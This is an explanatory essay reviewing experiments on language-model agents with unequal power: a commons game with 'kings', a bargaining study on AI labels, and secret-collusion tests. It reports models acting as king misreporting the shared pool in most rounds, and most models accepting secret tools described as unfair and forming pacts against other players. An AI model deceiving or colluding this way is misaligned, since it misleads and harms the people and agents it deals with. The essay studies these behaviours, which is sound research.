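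For the first six models, which Borah studied in most detail, the survival rate fell by an average of 53% with a boss, 77% with a king and 87% with a king who could misreport. Across all eleven models, the average fall with a boss was only 35%, but the other two averages hardly changed. So the harm a boss does depends heavily on the model, but most models failed with a king.

Five runs is a small number, and these were not very independent, because Borah used the setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible. Some sets of five runs came out identical. Still, a change from five survivals to none is hard to dismiss. The contrast between equal agents and a king also held at other settings for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with "Agent D" and "Agent A" made no meaningful difference for either model, so the results probably did not come only from imitating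 stories about greedy kings.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B date from 2024, and most of the other models date from 2025. All are well behind the best models of late 2026.

### What the king gains and loses

Borah also scored how equally the agents' earnings were divided. A score of 1 means all four earned the same, and 0.25 means one agent earned everything. With equal power, the first six models scored between 0.98 and 1. Their scores fell by an average of 4% with a boss, 11% with a king and 21% with a king who could misreport.

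These falls in equality are small compared with the loss of income, because a collapse hurt everyone. GPT-5's four agents earned $925 in total as equals and $185 with a king, but their equality score with a king was still 0.95. At the opposite extreme, when Grok-4.1 Fast's king could misreport, the peasants took nothing in the first round, the king took the whole $120, and the equality score was 0.25 in every run.

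A king that empties the pool usually hurts itself too. Suppose each peasant takes $12 every round, leaving $84. If the king takes all $84, it earns $28 and the game ends. If it takes $24, it earns $23 and the pool is full again in the next round. By taking $24 in each of the first eleven rounds and everything in the twelfth, the king would earn $281. Thompson expects this kind of restraint from a dominant AI that can keep taxing people.

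The early collapses are therefore mostly evidence of poor play, and a better strategist with the same power might leave weaker agents more. The models seem to have been capable of better play. In a separate test, Borah asked six of them to choose between taking the maximum at once and taking a sustainable amount over several rounds, and all six got at least 92% of the questions right. The game's instructions gave a formula for the payoff "this month", which may have drawn some models' attention away from later rounds.

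The peasants sometimes helped deplete the pool too. With o4-mini, they took more than a sustainable share in every round, which left little for the king to preserve. Gemini-3.1-Flash's peasants did the same, but its king took more than a sustainable share in only one of twelve rounds, and the pool survived.

As king, GPT-4o also held back until the last round, taking about $15 in each earlier round and about $75 in the last. In its reasoning for the last round, it wrote that sustainability no longer mattered.

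Even the strongest agent earned more when there was a limit on what it could take. With a boss, GPT-5's agents earned an average of $235 each, and the boss took more than the workers. With a king, all four agents together earned $185, so the king must have earned less than the boss. The software enforced the boss's limit, much as a court might enforce a law against someone who could not defy it.

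The king's freedom to lie mainly changed who got the money. In the six models that Borah examined, kings misreported the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. Most announced too low a figure, which gave the peasants a reason to take less and leave more for the king. On average, lying did not measurably shorten the time the pool lasted compared with an honest king, but it did give the king a larger share of the money.

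### How people used the same power

The rules come from *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), an experiment with people. As Borah describes it, 280 people played in groups of four, and each group played only once. In the 19 groups where a king could take from a common pool, the kings took $18.16 on average. With no later rounds, they would have earned the most by taking everything.

The models had more reason than people to hold back in the first round, because they knew that eleven more could follow. Some did and some didn't:

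| King | Average taken in the first round |
|---|---|
| o3 | $12.60 |
| GPT-4o | $17.40 |
| People | $18.16 |
| GPT-5 | $25.80 |
| o4-mini | $28.80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $60.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $72.60 |

Cox and colleagues also ran a version in which each player started with $30 of their own and chose how much to put into a shared fund. The possible payoffs were the same as before, but the kings took an average of only $0.63. They apparently treated money that others had contributed very differently from money that had belonged to everyone from the start. Borah did not try this version with language models, so it is unknown whether AI agents would respect earlier ownership in the same way.

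### Being included and being paid equally

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) measured separately how often players got into a deal and how much they earned from it. All 2,234 players were people, who bargained in groups of three, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI". Players did not know their own label. The instructions described the AI players to some groups as independent agents and to others as agents acting for a person.

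Each group divided 12 points ten times. Any two players could make a deal by staying on the same division for ten seconds, and the third could join them. Anyone outside the deal got nothing. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and lost value steadily until it was worthless after two minutes. The software carried out every deal. The players had equal votes and resources and differed only in their labels.

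In groups with both labels, the players whom others saw as AI earned about 18% less:

| | Labelled Human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |
| Average earnings over all rounds | £0.879 | £0.725 |

Most of the 15-pence gap in earnings came from the terms of the deals. If players labelled AI had joined deals as often as the others, but still on the terms they actually got, about 11 pence of the gap would have remained. A rule guaranteeing everyone a place in the deal would therefore have done little to equalise earnings.

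Across all the groups, all three players joined the deal in 57.8% of the 6,638 rounds that ended in agreement and had complete records. This is far more inclusive than the simple theory of majority bargaining predicts, since in that theory two players share everything and the third gets nothing. But in these three-way deals, players labelled AI in mixed groups still earned £0.117 less per round. One possible reason is that a player who would otherwise get nothing will accept even a poor share of a deal the other two have already settled on.

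The gap is unlikely to be zero, because its 95% confidence interval ran from about 7 to 16 pence. But Godazgar and colleagues did not plan this comparison before collecting the data, so it is weaker evidence than their main result. It also covers only deals that the players reached.

The difference appeared in the opening offers. Players labelled Human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the Human and 2.4 to the AI. Players labelled AI, who did not know they had that label, offered 3.2 to the Human and 2.6 to the AI. The gap in earnings did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds, and it was about the same whether the AI was supposedly independent or acting for a person.

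This suggests that people could lose money by sending an AI agent to a negotiation, even if it bargains as well as they do. A rule that makes agents identify themselves as AI, which Pattison and colleagues favour, might increase that loss. But real AI agents may bargain differently from the people in this experiment, who were all in the United States. An AI agent on the other side also may not be affected by the label.

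### When two agents secretly join forces

Agents that start out equal can gain power over others by forming an alliance. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered language models in four-player games a secret tool, either a private message channel or private hints about strategy. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner accepted too. Zeng and Rudzicz told the agents that the tool was unfair to the other players.

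Ten of twelve models accepted offers at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer, but both often accepted the same tools when the description was neutral. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also changed their answers depending on the wording. Even when one model accepted, its chosen partner could prevent the alliance by refusing. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hints, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, and because Claude always refused, only 3% of these alliances went ahead.

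Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small models from 2024 play two games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and say what the cards are. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and losing a challenge raises the risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. Players can also freeze each other for a few turns.

On the same equality score that Borah used, both tools concentrated the rewards:

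| Game | No secret tool | Private channel | Private hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar | 0.741 | 0.595 | 0.694 |
| Cleanup | 0.937 | 0.670 | 0.786 |

In Liar's Bar, allies with a private channel challenged 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. They bluffed only slightly more often, but their partners let the bluffs go unchallenged. In Cleanup, the players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning the river and freezing opponents, and their scores barely rose after that.

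The results for the private channel are more informative than those for the hints. The hints for Liar's Bar told allies not to challenge each other, so those agents may only have been following instructions. Over the private channel, agents themselves proposed such pacts in 74% of their messages, and they largely kept them although nobody enforced them. A strong pair may therefore be able to work together against the rest without outside enforcement. The evidence is limited, though, because each condition had only three random starting points.

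### Whether groups hold together when members differ

A group is stable if no member would rather leave. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* tested stability with six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. The agents formed groups to answer questions that needed different skills. One agent at a time could switch groups, for up to 30 rounds.

When the researchers asked each agent which group it preferred, 41.8% of trials ended in a stable arrangement. Asking the agents to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and instructing them to compare each group's skills, coordination costs and value per member raised it to 73.2%. Much of the instability came from agents that gave different answers to the same question. With the detailed instructions, agents repeated their answer 86% of the time, up from 64%.

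The experiment gives little information about what a weak member would get. Each group had to divide its value equally, so a strong agent could not ask for more and a weak one could not offer to take less. An agent could also join a group without its members' consent, so no group could exclude an agent the way A and B excluded C.

Equal treatment may not last when the agents' interests differ greatly. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had two agents buy a good whose price rose with the total amount they bought. In one game, each unit was worth 15 to either agent, and the price per unit equalled the total number of units bought. The agents started by buying 5 units each and earned 25 each. By the fifth round, both had cut back to 3.75 units and earned about 28 each.

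The agents gave fairness as a reason for matching each other's purchases. When one valued the good slightly more than the other, they still bought similar amounts. When the difference was large, they stopped matching and each did what was best for itself. The change was sudden, but Yao, Chen and Zhang do not report how large the difference had to be or how many times they ran the test. They used the version of Gemini Pro whose model card is dated February 2026. In a related game, their instructions to the agents explicitly recommended cooperation.

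Matching fails in an invented case where each unit is worth 21 to agent A and still 15 to agent B. If each does what is best for itself, A buys 9 units and B buys 3, for profits of 81 and 9. A has no reason to agree to always buy equal amounts, because it could then earn at most about 55. The total profit is largest when A buys 10.5 units and B buys none, which earns A about 110. Both could gain if A paid B more than 9 to stay out, but the game had no payments. Agents with similar interests can do well by copying each other, but very different agents may need a contract.

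### Unequal resources and enforceable contracts

None of these experiments combines unequal resources with contracts that the agents can enforce. Borah's agents had very unequal power, but they could not negotiate, form a coalition, pay each other, or sign contracts, and there was no court. The players in the three-way bargaining game could make binding deals but had equal resources. The collapses under a king are therefore evidence about what happens without a shared legal framework and cannot show that bargaining under one would fail.

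Other experiments come closer to testing groups of agents with unequal power. Anthropic's Project Deal had many participants, and the deals their agents made were honoured, but everyone started with the same $100 and each deal was between two people. In the board game CT-Bench, players had unequal positions and could write contracts that the software enforced, but there were only two players, so nobody could form a coalition against a third.

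Borah's game could be extended to test this. Suppose the peasants have left $84 in the pool in the last round. If the king takes it all, it earns $28 instead of $21, a gain of $7, and the three peasants lose $63 between them. If the peasants paid the king between $7 and $63 to leave the money alone, everyone would be better off. Even one peasant could afford to pay the king more than $7, since each would otherwise lose $21.

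In one version of the test, the software would enforce such a deal on everyone. In another, it would bind only the peasants, so they would have to promise to pay the king after it had held back. In a third, the king could also take whatever the peasants had earned, so they would have nothing safe to offer. Comparing the three would separate the effect of the king's strength from the effect of its freedom to break the law.
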